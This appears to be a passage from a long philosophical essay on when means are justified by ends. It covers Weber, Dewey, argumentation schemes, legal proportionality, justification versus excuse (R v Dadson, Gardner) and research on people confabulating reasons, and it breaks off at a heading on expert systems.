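The contrast between weighing a means and refusing it outright resembles one that the German sociologist Max Weber drew in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. An *instrumentally rational* agent weighs her ends, the means to them and the likely side effects against one another. A *value-rational* agent acts on a conscious belief that some way of acting is valuable for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. For example, a woman might refuse to inform on a friend even though she knows that the police will find him anyway. Weber remarks that value-rational action always looks irrational from the instrumental point of view, and that it looks more irrational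 the more absolute the value is, because the agent then pays less attention to consequences.

Weber was classifying the ways in which sociologists can understand what people do, so calling an action rational in either sense doesn't justify it. A fanatic may be perfectly value-rational. Weber also doubted how far reasoning could go in criticizing ultimate values. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, he held that a person can learn from science whether her means will work, what else they will bring about and which of her other values she will have to sacrifice, but that she has to make the choice herself.

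The American philosopher John Dewey thought that goals were more open to criticism than this. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retells Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. Some people first taste it when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argues that this would not be absurd if we could judge the value of a goal without considering the means. He thinks we learn whether a goal is worth having partly by learning what it takes to achieve it, and that we often revise the goal as a result. In his view, "the end justifies the means" sounds plausible only if we assume that the means will produce the end we want and nothing else.

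Dewey had made a similar point against Leon Trotsky in 1938. Trotsky had written that only an end can justify a means, and that the end also needs to be justified. Dewey agreed that we should judge means by their consequences, but objected that Trotsky had derived the need for class struggle from a supposed law of history instead of examining what the struggle would bring about.

Dewey's method depends on our already caring about what the means destroy. The people in Lamb's story presumably value their houses more than their dinner, so they have made a mistake by their own standards. But if Galahad finds out that his goal requires the deaths of millions of Paraguayans, he will still think it just as worth having. Dewey also cannot easily allow for means that are forbidden whatever they achieve, since on his view the consequences are what count.

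### An argument scheme with critical questions

Researchers on argument have tried to turn such challenges into a checklist. An *argumentation scheme* is a pattern of argument that creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. The presumption lasts until someone raises a *critical question* that the defender can't answer. In 1996 Douglas Walton proposed a scheme for reasoning about action: G is a goal for an agent, doing A is sufficient for her to achieve G, so she ought to do A. This is the inference that failed for the madman and his nuclear button, though Walton offers it only as a presumption. His four critical questions are whether there are other ways to achieve the goal, whether the action is possible, whether the agent has other goals to consider, and whether the action has other consequences to consider. He doesn't include the question of whether the goal is worth achieving.

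Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a value to the scheme in *Value-based Argumentation*, because without one we have no basis for calling an alternative better or worse. In their version, the argument is that in circumstances R we should do A to reach new circumstances S, which will realise goal G and so promote value V. In the driver's case, R is that his friend has a ruptured appendix and the hospital is across town. A is driving fast and breaking traffic laws, S is arriving sooner, G is that surgeons treat his friend in time, and V is human life.

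*Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) uses an example to show why S, G and V need to be separate. A man in Liverpool plans to catch the 1.30 train to London, where a friend is about to leave for Australia. If he only wants to be in London by 4.30, he could get there another way. If he wants to see his friend, he could drive to Heathrow and say goodbye at the airport. If he cares about the friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough. So whether a means was necessary depends on which of these we take to be the point of the action.

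Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions. The table groups them by what they attack.

| What the critic attacks | Critical questions | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, and the steps from action to value | Are the circumstances as described? Will the action have the stated consequences? Will they realise the goal? Does the goal promote the value? | Was it really his appendix? Would speeding get him there sooner? |
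| The choice of means | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences? To realise the same goal? To promote the same value? | Could an ambulance have taken him? |
| Side effects | Does the action set back the same value? Does it set back another value? Does it promote another value? | Could he have killed someone on the way? |
| What the action rules out | Does it prevent another action that would promote another value? | Did he abandon anyone else who needed him? |
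| Possibility | Are the circumstances possible? The action? The consequences? The goal? | Could a car get through the traffic at all? |
| The value | Is it a legitimate value? | Is a human life worth saving? |
| Other people's actions | Could others act so as to lead to a different result? | Might another car pull out at the lights? |

The driver's account deals with some of these questions. He states the circumstances as he saw them, names the value, and admits that his driving set back courtesy and respect for the law. He doesn't mention other ways of getting treatment, and although he was careful about other cars, he doesn't mention people on the pavement. The question of whether the action sets back the *same* value, human life, is especially awkward for him, because a crash could kill his friend or a pedestrian.

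The scheme has no critical question about whether this agent is the right one to pursue the goal, so the shopkeeper with a thief in his cellar could pass. It also has none about whether the action is permissible. A critic can treat a prohibition as protecting another value that the action sets back, but the agent can reply that he ranks that value lower. To represent a means that is off limits whatever it achieves, we would have to require everyone to rank the relevant value first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon already do this for truth, to stop people from treating their wishes as facts.

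Asking whether the value is legitimate is also a weaker challenge than it seems. Atkinson and colleagues sort disputes into those about what is true, those about what is best and those about representation, meaning the language and logic that the parties use. They put disputes over whether a value is worth promoting in the last group, and suggest that the parties can avoid them by agreeing on their terms beforehand. In their formal version, a value is legitimate if it is on a list that the parties share. This is reasonable for software agents built to work together. But if Galahad says he is promoting the purity of the world, his victims' quarrel with him isn't about language, since they understand him well enough.

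### The legal test of proportionality

Judges have a shorter test, which they use when a public authority limits someone's rights in order to achieve something. Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, a lecture by the President of the UK Supreme Court, traces the idea of proportionality back to Aristotle and the legal standard to German administrative law. The British version follows Canadian cases, and its leading authority is a 2013 judgment about the government's decision to shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets. It has four steps:

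1. *Legitimate aim:* Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. *Suitability:* Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. *Necessity:* Was there a less intrusive measure that would not have compromised the aim unacceptably?
4. *Balance:* Does the harm to people's rights outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will contribute to achieving it?

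British judges had accepted the first three steps by 2001 but did not clearly acknowledge the fourth until the bank's case. Reed quotes the Canadian Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, who says the fourth step is essential because the first three all start from the measure's purpose and only the fourth takes full account of its effects on people. If the only way to stop litter in a park were to imprison everyone who visited it, doing so could be both suitable and necessary.

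The proportionality test doesn't cover every challenge to a means. A court first considers whether the interference with a right has a proper basis in law, and if it has none, the court doesn't go on to consider proportionality. The European Convention on Human Rights also states some rights in absolute terms, including the right not to be tortured, so a government that has tortured someone can't defend itself by showing that its aim was important and that nothing milder would have worked.

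The hospital driver is not a public authority, so a British court would instead consider a defence called duress of circumstances, which requires that he acted reasonably and proportionately to avoid death or serious injury. But the four steps still help organize the argument about him. Saving a life is an important enough aim to justify breaking some traffic laws, and driving fast is a suitable means if it gets his friend to the surgeons sooner. At the third step, we should consider each of his actions separately. He may have needed to go through the red lights but could have slowed down at each one, and he needed to mount the pavement only if the road was blocked.

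The fourth step is harder than it looks, because of the words "to the extent that". The driving is supported only by the difference it makes to the friend's chance of survival, which may be worth much less than his life. A ruptured appendix can kill, but usually over hours or days, so saving five minutes might help very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving this way raises the friend's chance of survival from 95% to 97%. If it also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a bystander, the gain is twenty times the risk. If it creates a 3 in 100 chance, the driving can be expected to kill more people than it saves, even though the friend's survival is just as important.

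### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that the original drive passes both tests. We can then change one fact at a time and see where the defence fails.

| Change | Critical question he can't answer | Step of proportionality that fails |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance was two minutes away | Is there another way to realise the same goal? | Necessity |
| The friend had only a headache | Are the circumstances as described? | Legitimate aim, if the driver knew |
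| He put a pedestrian at serious risk | Does the action set back the same value, or another one? | Balance |

The driver's goal is just as important when an ambulance is available, and driving fast would still achieve it, but the ambulance crew would achieve it with less danger to everyone. If the ambulance were forty minutes away, waiting would still be less dangerous to other people, but it might compromise the goal unacceptably, so the drive could be necessary.

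The headache affects the defence differently depending on what the driver knew. If he knew it was a headache, his aim was to relieve it sooner, which isn't important enough to justify running red lights. If he honestly thought his friend was dying, his aim was important, but the defence fails at the suitability step because there was no life for the driving to save. Those who judge acts by the agent's view of the facts may still call the drive justified, at least if his mistake was reasonable. Those who judge by the actual facts will say he has an excuse, a plea that admits the act was wrong but denies or reduces his blame for it.

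In the case of the pedestrian, the driver had an important aim and may have had no other way to achieve it. Whether the drive was justified depends on how great the risk to the pedestrian was and how much weight that risk deserves. A pedestrian who gains nothing from the drive and never agreed to it may also deny that anyone is entitled to weigh her safety against someone else's need.

People can disagree about some of these failures more than others. Atkinson and Bench-Capon model this disagreement by treating an *audience* as a ranking of values, an idea they take from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman. For a given audience, an objection defeats an argument unless the audience ranks the argument's value above the objection's. For example, Sarah can't afford her holiday if she buys a new car. That is an objection to the holiday, but she can ignore it if she cares more about the holiday than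 the car.

The driver can't reject the objection about the headache in this way, because it is about what is true, and every audience has to put truth first. He can't reject the objection about the ambulance either, because it is based on his friend's life, the value he appeals to himself, and nobody can rank a value above itself. But an audience that ranked the friend's life above the pedestrian's safety could reject the third objection.

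That last result depends on how we describe the values. If we say that both the drive and the objection concern *human life*, the objection succeeds for every audience, however small the risk to the pedestrian, because a ranking of values doesn't take amounts into account. The fourth step of the proportionality test does take them into account, so it handles this case better.

### A norm in force and a norm with authority

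Both tests assume some norms. The argument scheme starts with a list of legitimate values, and a court starts with a convention that sets out people's rights. A critic can also challenge these norms.

A norm is in force when some people have enacted it, enforce it or expect others to follow it. That fact, like the fact that somebody has a goal, can explain an action without justifying it. In 1850 the United States Congress passed a Fugitive Slave Act that required citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. A marshal who returned a man to his owner "because the law requires it" may have explained why he did so, but whether he was right depends on whether that law had any authority over him.

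Philosophers sometimes distinguish *formal* from *authoritative* normativity. A standard is formally normative if people can comply with it or violate it. The rules of chess are formally normative, and so would be a secret society's rule that its members stick pins in flags. A standard is authoritative if people really have reason to comply with it. In a 1972 paper, Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette apply to us whether or not we care about them. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from someone who thinks the rule is silly. But it doesn't follow that this person has any reason to comply. Foot suspected that people who believe morality has a special authority need to explain how it differs from etiquette in this respect.

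A norm with no authority of its own can still affect what we ought to do, because other people act on it. People in Britain have an excellent reason to drive on the left, because everyone else does and driving on the right would risk hitting someone. They would have the same reason if the custom had grown up without any law.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz explains how a law can make a difference to what someone should do. He argues that a directive normally has authority over a person if she will do better at what she already has reason to do by following it than by relying on her own judgement. Speed limits often meet this condition, since many drivers overestimate their skill. The hospital driver may be right that his case is an exception, but he is frightened and his friend is groaning beside him, so he is not well placed to judge what speed is safe. On Raz's account, the law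 may therefore have more authority over him than he supposes.

Someone who breaks a norm may accept its authority but say that it doesn't cover her case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. If a visitor has a heart attack and an ambulance drives in, a sensible official will probably conclude that the rule wasn't meant to keep out ambulances, since it exists partly to keep visitors safe. Similarly, Aquinas held that a person who takes what he urgently needs from someone else's property isn't strictly a thief. The man at the neighbour's back door could make the same argument if the medicine is for a dying child. The hospital driver instead accepts that the traffic laws applied to him and argues that something more important outweighed them.

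### Where justification stops

We usually explain a norm's authority by citing another norm, and we can then ask why that one has authority. The speed limit is binding because a minister set it under powers that Parliament gave him, but we can still ask why anyone should obey Parliament. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought that lawyers have to stop at a basic norm that they presuppose. Hart thought that they stop at a practice among judges and other officials of treating certain things as law. Hart's answer ends the regress by identifying which norms are in force, but it doesn't explain why anyone should obey them.

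Goals produce the same regress. In Hume's 1751 example, a man exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but if we ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume concluded that something must be desirable on its own account. A sceptic will reply that we can only go on giving reasons for ever, argue in a circle or stop somewhere without a reason, and that none of these justifies anything.

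The sceptic is right that we have to stop somewhere, but some stopping places are better than others. "It would kill her" is a better place to stop than "it's Tuesday". Philosophers disagree about what makes it better. As Wallace and Kiesewetter describe the main positions, realists hold that there are facts about what we have reason to do that don't depend on our deliberations. Expressivists hold that a normative judgement expresses a desire, plan or similar attitude rather than reporting a fact. Kantian constructivists, such as Korsgaard, hold that the principles of practical reason bind us because we commit ourselves to them simply by acting.

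### Scanlon and Forst on justifying a norm to others

T. M. Scanlon and Rainer Forst approach the authority of moral norms by asking to whom we owe a justification. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. These principles regulate behaviour in general and are meant to be the basis for an informed, unforced agreement. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare her objection to it with other people's objections to the alternatives.

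The friend with the ruptured appendix can object to a principle that forbids dangerous driving even to save a life, because it would leave him to die in order to spare others a slight risk. Pedestrians can object to a more permissive principle because it would expose them to that risk, but if the risk is slight enough, his objection is stronger. If an ambulance is two minutes away, he no longer has a serious objection to a principle that requires the driver to wait for it.

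Scanlon compares individuals' objections one by one and doesn't add them up. In his example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can't rescue him without interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon says we must rescue him at once, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. This view is attractive, but it makes risk hard to deal with. If the driver passes a thousand pedestrians, each faces only a tiny chance of death and so has only a weak objection. Yet if he kills one of them, she loses as much as his friend stood to lose. Philosophers who broadly accept Scanlon's view disagree about whether her objection should be based on her risk beforehand or on what actually happens to her.

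Critics also argue that the appeal to reasonable rejection is redundant. If pedestrians can reject a principle because it would endanger them for the sake of a headache, then the danger already seems to explain why the act is wrong. Scanlon can answer that the danger is their reason for rejecting the principle, and that the act is wrong because the driver owes them a justification and can't give one. But this answer relies on our being able to recognise good reasons for rejecting principles, and Scanlon doesn't try to derive those reasons from anything more basic.

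In *The Right to Justification* (2007), Forst tries to say more precisely what makes a rejection reasonable. A moral norm is meant to bind everyone, so its defenders must have reasons for it that nobody can reject "reciprocally and generally". Reciprocity means that I may not claim for myself what I refuse to others, and that I may not assume that others share my values and interests or decide for them what their true interests are. Generality means that I may not leave out the objections of anyone whom the norm affects. The hospital driver must therefore be willing to let other people drive as he did even when his own child is on the pavement. The Fugitive Slave Act fails both requirements, because the lawmakers who wrote it claimed a freedom that they denied to others and ignored the objections of the people it harmed most.

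Forst holds that people have a right to this kind of justification, and that the first question of justice is who has the power to demand reasons and who has to give them. He thinks that recognising other people as beings to whom we owe reasons is already a moral insight, and that anyone who looks for a deeper reason to respect their right, such as self-interest, misunderstands that insight. Prichard similarly thought it a mistake to demand a reason to be moral.

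Galahad will be unmoved, since he thinks he owes Paraguayans nothing. Scanlon and Forst have no argument that is certain to persuade him, but they don't need one, because justifying a norm *to* someone means having reasons that she could not reasonably reject, and people often reject good reasons. However, Forst hasn't shown that someone who denies owing anyone a justification is making an error in reasoning, and a constructivist like Korsgaard would also want to show that.

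### When reasonable people disagree

Even people who accept that they owe one another reasons may reach different conclusions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote the philosopher John Searle, who thought that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree, because they might have conflicting values that were all rationally acceptable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that our beliefs have only one actual world to match, but there are many possible futures we might try to bring about. Someone who prefers equality to economic growth, for instance, need not be mistaken.

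This explanation fits Sarah's choice between a car and a holiday better than the driver's, because Sarah has to satisfy only herself. A driver who ranks his friend's life above a pedestrian's safety is also choosing for the pedestrian, who can ask why his ranking should decide what happens to her.

In a recent UK Supreme Court case, the judges applied the same proportionality test but disagreed about the result. *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) concerned Eugene Shvidler, a businessman whose assets the government had frozen worldwide in March 2022. The sanctions were meant to pressure Russia to end its war against Ukraine, and people subject to such sanctions need not have done anything wrong. Four of the five judges upheld the sanctions. Lord Leggatt dissented, concluding that they were disproportionate. According to Datar, in *Proportionality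 and judicial deference*, he stressed that Shvidler's association with the oligarch Roman Abramovich had been lawful, that the sanctions had devastated him and his family, and that they cut him off indefinitely from nearly all his money.

All five judges knew the aim, the means and the test, but they disagreed about how to weigh the harm to Shvidler and about the role of a judge. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) describes Leggatt's view of that role as strikingly at odds with the majority's. British courts give some weight to the government's own assessment of proportionality, so the judges also had to decide how much. Reed, who was in the majority, says this depends on the government's expertise and constitutional responsibility compared with the court's.

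When such a disagreement persists, people often need a procedure for deciding what to do. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a government in which advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between values. The procedure needs a justification that people on the losing side could accept, perhaps that their objections were heard and could have changed the result. They may then be bound by the result even if they still think it wrong. A procedure also can't make every defence succeed. If the friend had a headache or the ambulance was at the corner, the hospital driver can't defend himself by appealing to a ranking of values, and a vote in his favour would not make the drive necessary.

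## Whether the reason that justifies must be the reason the agent acted on

The hospital driver defended his speeding by citing his reason for it, that his friend's life was in danger. Suppose instead that he sped only because he enjoys it, and would have driven just as fast with a healthy passenger. His friend would still have needed surgery, and speeding would still have got him there sooner. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the danger to the friend would still justify the speeding.

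### Justifications and excuses

J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) contains the classic statement of how justifications differ from excuses. Someone accused of doing something wrong offers a justification if he accepts that he did it but argues that it was right, or at least permissible. He offers an excuse if he admits that it was bad but denies that he was fully responsible, perhaps because somebody nudged him. For example, if you drop a tea-tray to head off a quarrel, you have a justification, but if you drop it because of a wasp, you have only an excuse.

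Austin adds that "blame" can mean two things. Someone who blames me for breaking a vase may disapprove of my breaking it, or she may hold me responsible for something that was plainly bad. We answer the first kind of blame with a justification and the second with an excuse, though few excuses clear us completely, since someone who pleads clumsiness has still been clumsy. Excuses must also meet norms of their own. We can plead that we trod on a snail inadvertently, but not a baby, because people ought to look where they are going.

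Some pleas are ambiguous. A man who says his victim provoked him may mean that he lost control, which would be an excuse, or that he was entitled to retaliate, which would be a justification. Baron points out in *Excuses, Excuses* that both kinds of plea, unlike diplomatic immunity, exculpate people, but that it has proved difficult to agree on how they differ.

Philosophers disagree about whether a justified act can still be wrong. The legal philosopher John Gardner's *In Defence of Defences* describes a "closure" view, which he finds in both the utilitarians and Kant. On this view, an action is wrong only if it is wrong once we have considered everything for and against it. In *Justifications and Reasons* (1996), Gardner argues that a justification defeats the reasons against an act without cancelling them. On his account, the hospital driver may have something to regret, and perhaps owes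 an apology to the people he frightened, even if he was right to drive as he did. Gardner also holds that an act with nothing against it needs no justification, though we can always ask why someone did it.

### The light switch

It can be unclear whether a person needs an excuse. In Thomson's example, someone flips a light switch and unforeseeably burns a neighbour. If all the facts bear on what she ought to do, she ought not to have flipped the switch, but her ignorance excuses her. If only the facts she could have known are relevant, she did nothing wrong and needs no excuse.

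Philosophers call the second view *perspectivism*. Some of its defenders argue that reasons are supposed to guide us, and that a fact can't guide someone who has no access to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this argument by distinguishing two senses of "able". A person typing in her office is able to drive, in the sense of knowing how, even if her car is miles away. Similarly, the woman at the switch is able to respond to the danger, since she would leave the switch alone if somebody told her about it. The argument works only if a reason must be one she can respond to there and then, and it isn't obvious why we should accept that.

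One of Gardner's examples seems to favour counting all the facts. A man who can't swim watches someone drowning in a stormy sea. He has no reason to *try* to save her, since trying would be pointless, but Gardner thinks the man's horror shows that he still has a reason to save her. The woman whose neighbour is burned will also be horrified when she sees the burns. But people are horrified when lightning kills someone too, so horror may show only that something terrible has happened.

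Some philosophers instead distinguish two senses of "ought". Given all the facts, the woman ought to have left the switch alone, but given what she knew, she was free to flip it. We hope to reach the first kind of judgement when we deliberate or take advice. The second is more useful for deciding whether someone was irrational or to blame. This seems right, so "Was she justified?" has no single answer until we say which judgement we want.

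### Constable Dadson

In Thomson's case, a fact that the agent doesn't know counts against her act, whereas in the English case of *R v Dadson* (1850) such a fact counted in favour of the act. According to the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith's *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* (1989), Dadson was a constable assigned to watch a copse from which thieves had been taking wood. A man came out carrying stolen wood, ignored Dadson's calls to stop and ran away. Dadson had no other way to stop him, so he shot him in the leg.

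The court assumed that it was lawful to wound an escaping felon to arrest him. But stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief already had two convictions for it. This thief did, though Dadson didn't know that. The trial judge told the jury that the felony could not justify the wounding if Dadson didn't know of it. The jury convicted him, and the judges who reviewed the case thought the conviction was right.

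Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, describes a "simple view" on which a person is justified if there was a reason for what he did that the reasons against doing it did not defeat. On this view, it doesn't matter what he knew or why he did it. If the law was right to permit the wounding of felons, the simple view implies that Dadson was justified.

Gardner disagrees, holding that an act is justified only if there was a reason for it *and* the agent acted for that reason. Dadson didn't know about the felony, so it can't have been his reason for shooting. On Gardner's view, a constable who knew the thief was a felon but shot him over a private grudge would have no justification either. Gardner also rejects the compromise that Dadson had an "objective" justification but not a "subjective" one. He thinks the reason that applied and the reason that moved the agent are two parts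 of a single justification, and Dadson had only the first.

This view treats facts the agent didn't know differently depending on whether they count for or against the act. The danger to the neighbour can deprive the woman at the light switch of a justification, but the thief's record can't give Dadson one. Gardner can defend this difference by pointing out that people act on reasons in favour of what they do, never on reasons against it. So it makes sense to ask whether the agent acted on the reasons in favour, while the reasons against need only have existed.

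The lawyer Glanville Williams thought the court had decided Dadson's case wrongly. He argued that if it was right, a British soldier who kills an enemy in action, believing he is killing his own drill sergeant, is guilty of murder, which Williams found preposterous. Smith agrees that it would be, but replies that English law defines murder as killing someone "under the Queen's peace", which an enemy soldier is not. The soldier therefore hasn't committed murder, whatever he believed. Dadson's act, by contrast, fitted the definition of his offence unless the shooting was lawful, and the court had to decide whether it was.

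Smith discusses another case that is a closer comparison. A hangman executes a condemned man without waiting for authority, not knowing that it has just been given. He does only what the law requires of him, and it is at least awkward to call the execution murder.

Smith thinks the choice in these cases is a matter of policy, not logic. He approves of the decision in Dadson because it was pure chance that the thief was a felon, and this didn't make Dadson's conduct any better. But a defender of the simple view can agree that Dadson behaved badly. Paul Robinson, who thinks that the facts alone justify, would convict such a person of an attempt rather than the full offence. Parliament has sometimes preferred Williams's approach. A 1984 Act allowed anyone to arrest a person who was committing certain offences, even without grounds for suspecting him. Smith adds that anyone who used force under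 this power still had to be trying to make an arrest.

Gardner later decided that his two conditions were not enough. Edwards explains why with an eye surgeon who operates on a patient to improve her sight. He believes she hasn't consented but thinks the improvement is reason enough. In fact she has consented, so improving her sight is an undefeated reason to operate. Since he acts on that reason, he meets both of Gardner's original conditions, yet he was ready to operate against her will. Gardner's later view adds that the agent must have been reasoning well enough to have had an excuse if his reason had turned out to be inadequate. The surgeon fails this condition, because without her consent he would have had no excuse.

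The added condition also helps with Dadson's case. One could say that he shot in order to stop a thief, and that the thief's record, which he didn't know about, made this a sufficient reason in law. He would then meet the original conditions but still fail the new one, since he had no excuse for shooting someone who, as far as he knew, was not a felon.

The table also includes the case of a woman who kills a man as he rushes at her with a sword. She does not know that he is no threat to anyone.

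| | Facts alone | Gardner in 1996 | Gardner's later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light switch | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| The harmless swordsman | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Dadson, on Gardner's account of his reasons | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| The eye surgeon | Justified | Justified | Not justified |

A perspectivist would say that the women in the first two cases were justified, because neither could have known the fact that counted against her act.

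Edwards points out an odd consequence of the later view. If everyone who has a justification also reasons well enough to have an excuse, and courts acquit people who have either, a court never needs to ask whether a defendant was justified, only whether he meets the conditions for an excuse.

Much of this disagreement disappears if we ask separately whether an act was permissible and whether the agent was justified in doing it. The thief's record is relevant to whether the act was permissible, and Dadson's ignorance is relevant to whether he was justified. Permissibility does not generally depend on why the agent acted, except where norms apply to motives, as with the corrupt Chancellor's use of her office.

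### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would not notice being overcharged. He does this because it is good for business. His customers have no complaint, and he does what he ought to do, but Kant denies that his action has *moral worth*, meaning that he deserves moral credit for it. Like Lancelot's campaign for the rainforest, his fair pricing is a good thing done for an unrelated reason.

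On Kant's view, the shopkeeper would deserve this credit only if he were honest because it was his duty. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits instead require that the agent act for the reasons that *make* the act right, whether or not she thinks of it as right. Arpaly (2002) discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though Huck believes he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit despite his mistaken moral beliefs if he is responding to Jim's humanity.

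This condition is hard to state precisely. In an example from Markovits (2010), someone runs into a burning house because a child is trapped inside, but only because he expects a reward. The child's danger is a reason to go in, and in a sense it is his reason, yet he isn't responding to it as a moral reason. Markovits concludes that to meet the condition he must care about the child for the child's own sake. Other philosophers instead require moral knowledge, such as knowing that the fact he acts on is a good reason. Unless knowing how to respond to a reason is enough, this requirement is hard to square with Huck, who thinks he has no good reason to help Jim.

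An agent can also act for a reason without having it in mind. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner safely after its engines had lost all thrust, said afterwards that he hadn't been thinking about the possible loss of life and suggested that the thought would have distracted him. It would be absurd to give him less credit because he wasn't thinking about it.

### Whether people know why they acted

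To apply Gardner's condition or Kant's, we need to know which reason a person acted on. Asking her may not tell us, because psychologists have found that people can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose those further to the right, with 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices going to the four pairs from left to right. People explained their choices by citing features such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied, when asked, that it could have made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much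 as an outsider would.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) objected that position may have affected the choices only indirectly. If people looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, they would tend to choose a pair on the right, but they would still be choosing by apparent quality, as they said they were. Position would then be an explanatory reason for the choice without being anyone's motivating reason. The direction of the effect also varies between experiments. Paul Rodway and colleagues (2012) found that people choosing from a row preferred the item in the middle.

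*Choice blindness* experiments avoid this objection, because they get people to explain a choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some of the fifteen trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Even on a generous count, participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some cited features that only this face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices.

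Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral opinions. They asked 160 people how much they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

In the photograph experiment, participants may have described what was attractive about the face in front of them rather than trying to recall why they had chosen it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants go back over how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. People may therefore be able to find out more about their reasons than they do when asked casually.

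These experiments are good evidence that a false account can sound just like a true one, even to the person giving it. They are much weaker evidence about how often people are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks where the options differed little or little was at stake. Someone who has spent a month deciding whether to move abroad probably knows more about her reasons than a shopper comparing identical stockings does.

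### What giving reasons is for

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory of reasoning would make such mistakes less surprising. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, not to make better decisions on their own. This would explain why we find reasons for our own side so easily and examine them so little.

In an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues (2016), people wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then assessed arguments presented as other participants', one of which was their own. Of those who didn't recognise it, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if it supported a wrong answer. People apparently check an argument more carefully, and better, when they think someone else is trying to convince them.

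An obvious objection is that people also reason profitably alone, as when they plan a journey or look for a mistake in their accounts. Mercier and Sperber can reply that people often reason alone to prepare for questions from others, but this seems strained for someone planning a solitary walk. Even if Mercier and Sperber are right about what giving reasons is for, it doesn't follow that the reasons people give are usually false, because a true account may be the easiest to defend. They also stress that giving a reason commits us to some extent. If I defend a decision as fair, others will expect me to be fair next time.

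Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that people can benefit from post hoc rationalization, in which they make up reasons that did not produce their act. Much of what we do comes from habit, instinct or custom, which may contain good information that we have never put into words. We can in effect apply inverse planning to ourselves, asking what beliefs and desires would have made sense of our act. By then adopting those beliefs and desires, we can use the information in reasoning.

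Suppose a cook always boils kidney beans hard for ten minutes because her mother did. When a guest asks why, she says that it makes them safe to eat. Her answer is true, but it wasn't why she boiled them. Once she believes it, she will know to boil the beans before putting them in a slow cooker.

This works only if the habit was a good one. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant because she dislikes his accent, without realising it, and tells herself that he lacked experience. If she adopts this rationalization, she will come to think experience matters more than it does and be less likely to notice her prejudice. Cushman calls rationalization a useful *fiction*, so he doesn't claim that it gives our real reasons for acting. He explains why rationalizing might benefit us on the whole, but it may not in a particular case.

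### From a justification back to a motive

The manager's justification may still be good. If the job really needed experience that the applicant lacked, that was a reason to reject him. But a colleague who had never met either of them could have given the same justification, so it is poor evidence of her motive.

How poor her justification is as evidence of her motive depends on what she would have said if something else had moved her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we initially think she is equally likely to have rejected him for his inexperience or for his accent, and she says it was his inexperience. If she would have said this with probability 0.9 in either case, Bayes' rule leaves the probability that inexperience moved her at 0.5. If she would have said it with probability 0.9 when inexperience moved her but only 0.5 when the accent did, the probability rises to about 0.64. A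 more convincing justification raises it further only if she would find such a justification harder to give when it wasn't her real reason.

We can learn more from what she does when the reason she cites is present and the other is absent. If she has hired equally inexperienced people whose accents she liked, inexperience probably wasn't why she rejected him. Nisbett and Wilson also found the effect of position by comparing choices instead of relying on what people said, and researchers make similar comparisons to test the reasoning that language models write out. The applicant can accept that he lacked the experience and still complain that he lost the job because of his accent.

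## Artificial agents built to explain and to justify what they do

The manager who rejected an applicant had no record of her motives, so she had to infer them and could be wrong. Programmers can make a program record each step as it runs, and since the 1970s researchers have used such records to let programs account for what they do. They soon found that a complete record of how a program reached a decision may not show whether the decision was good.

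### Expert systems and the missing rationale

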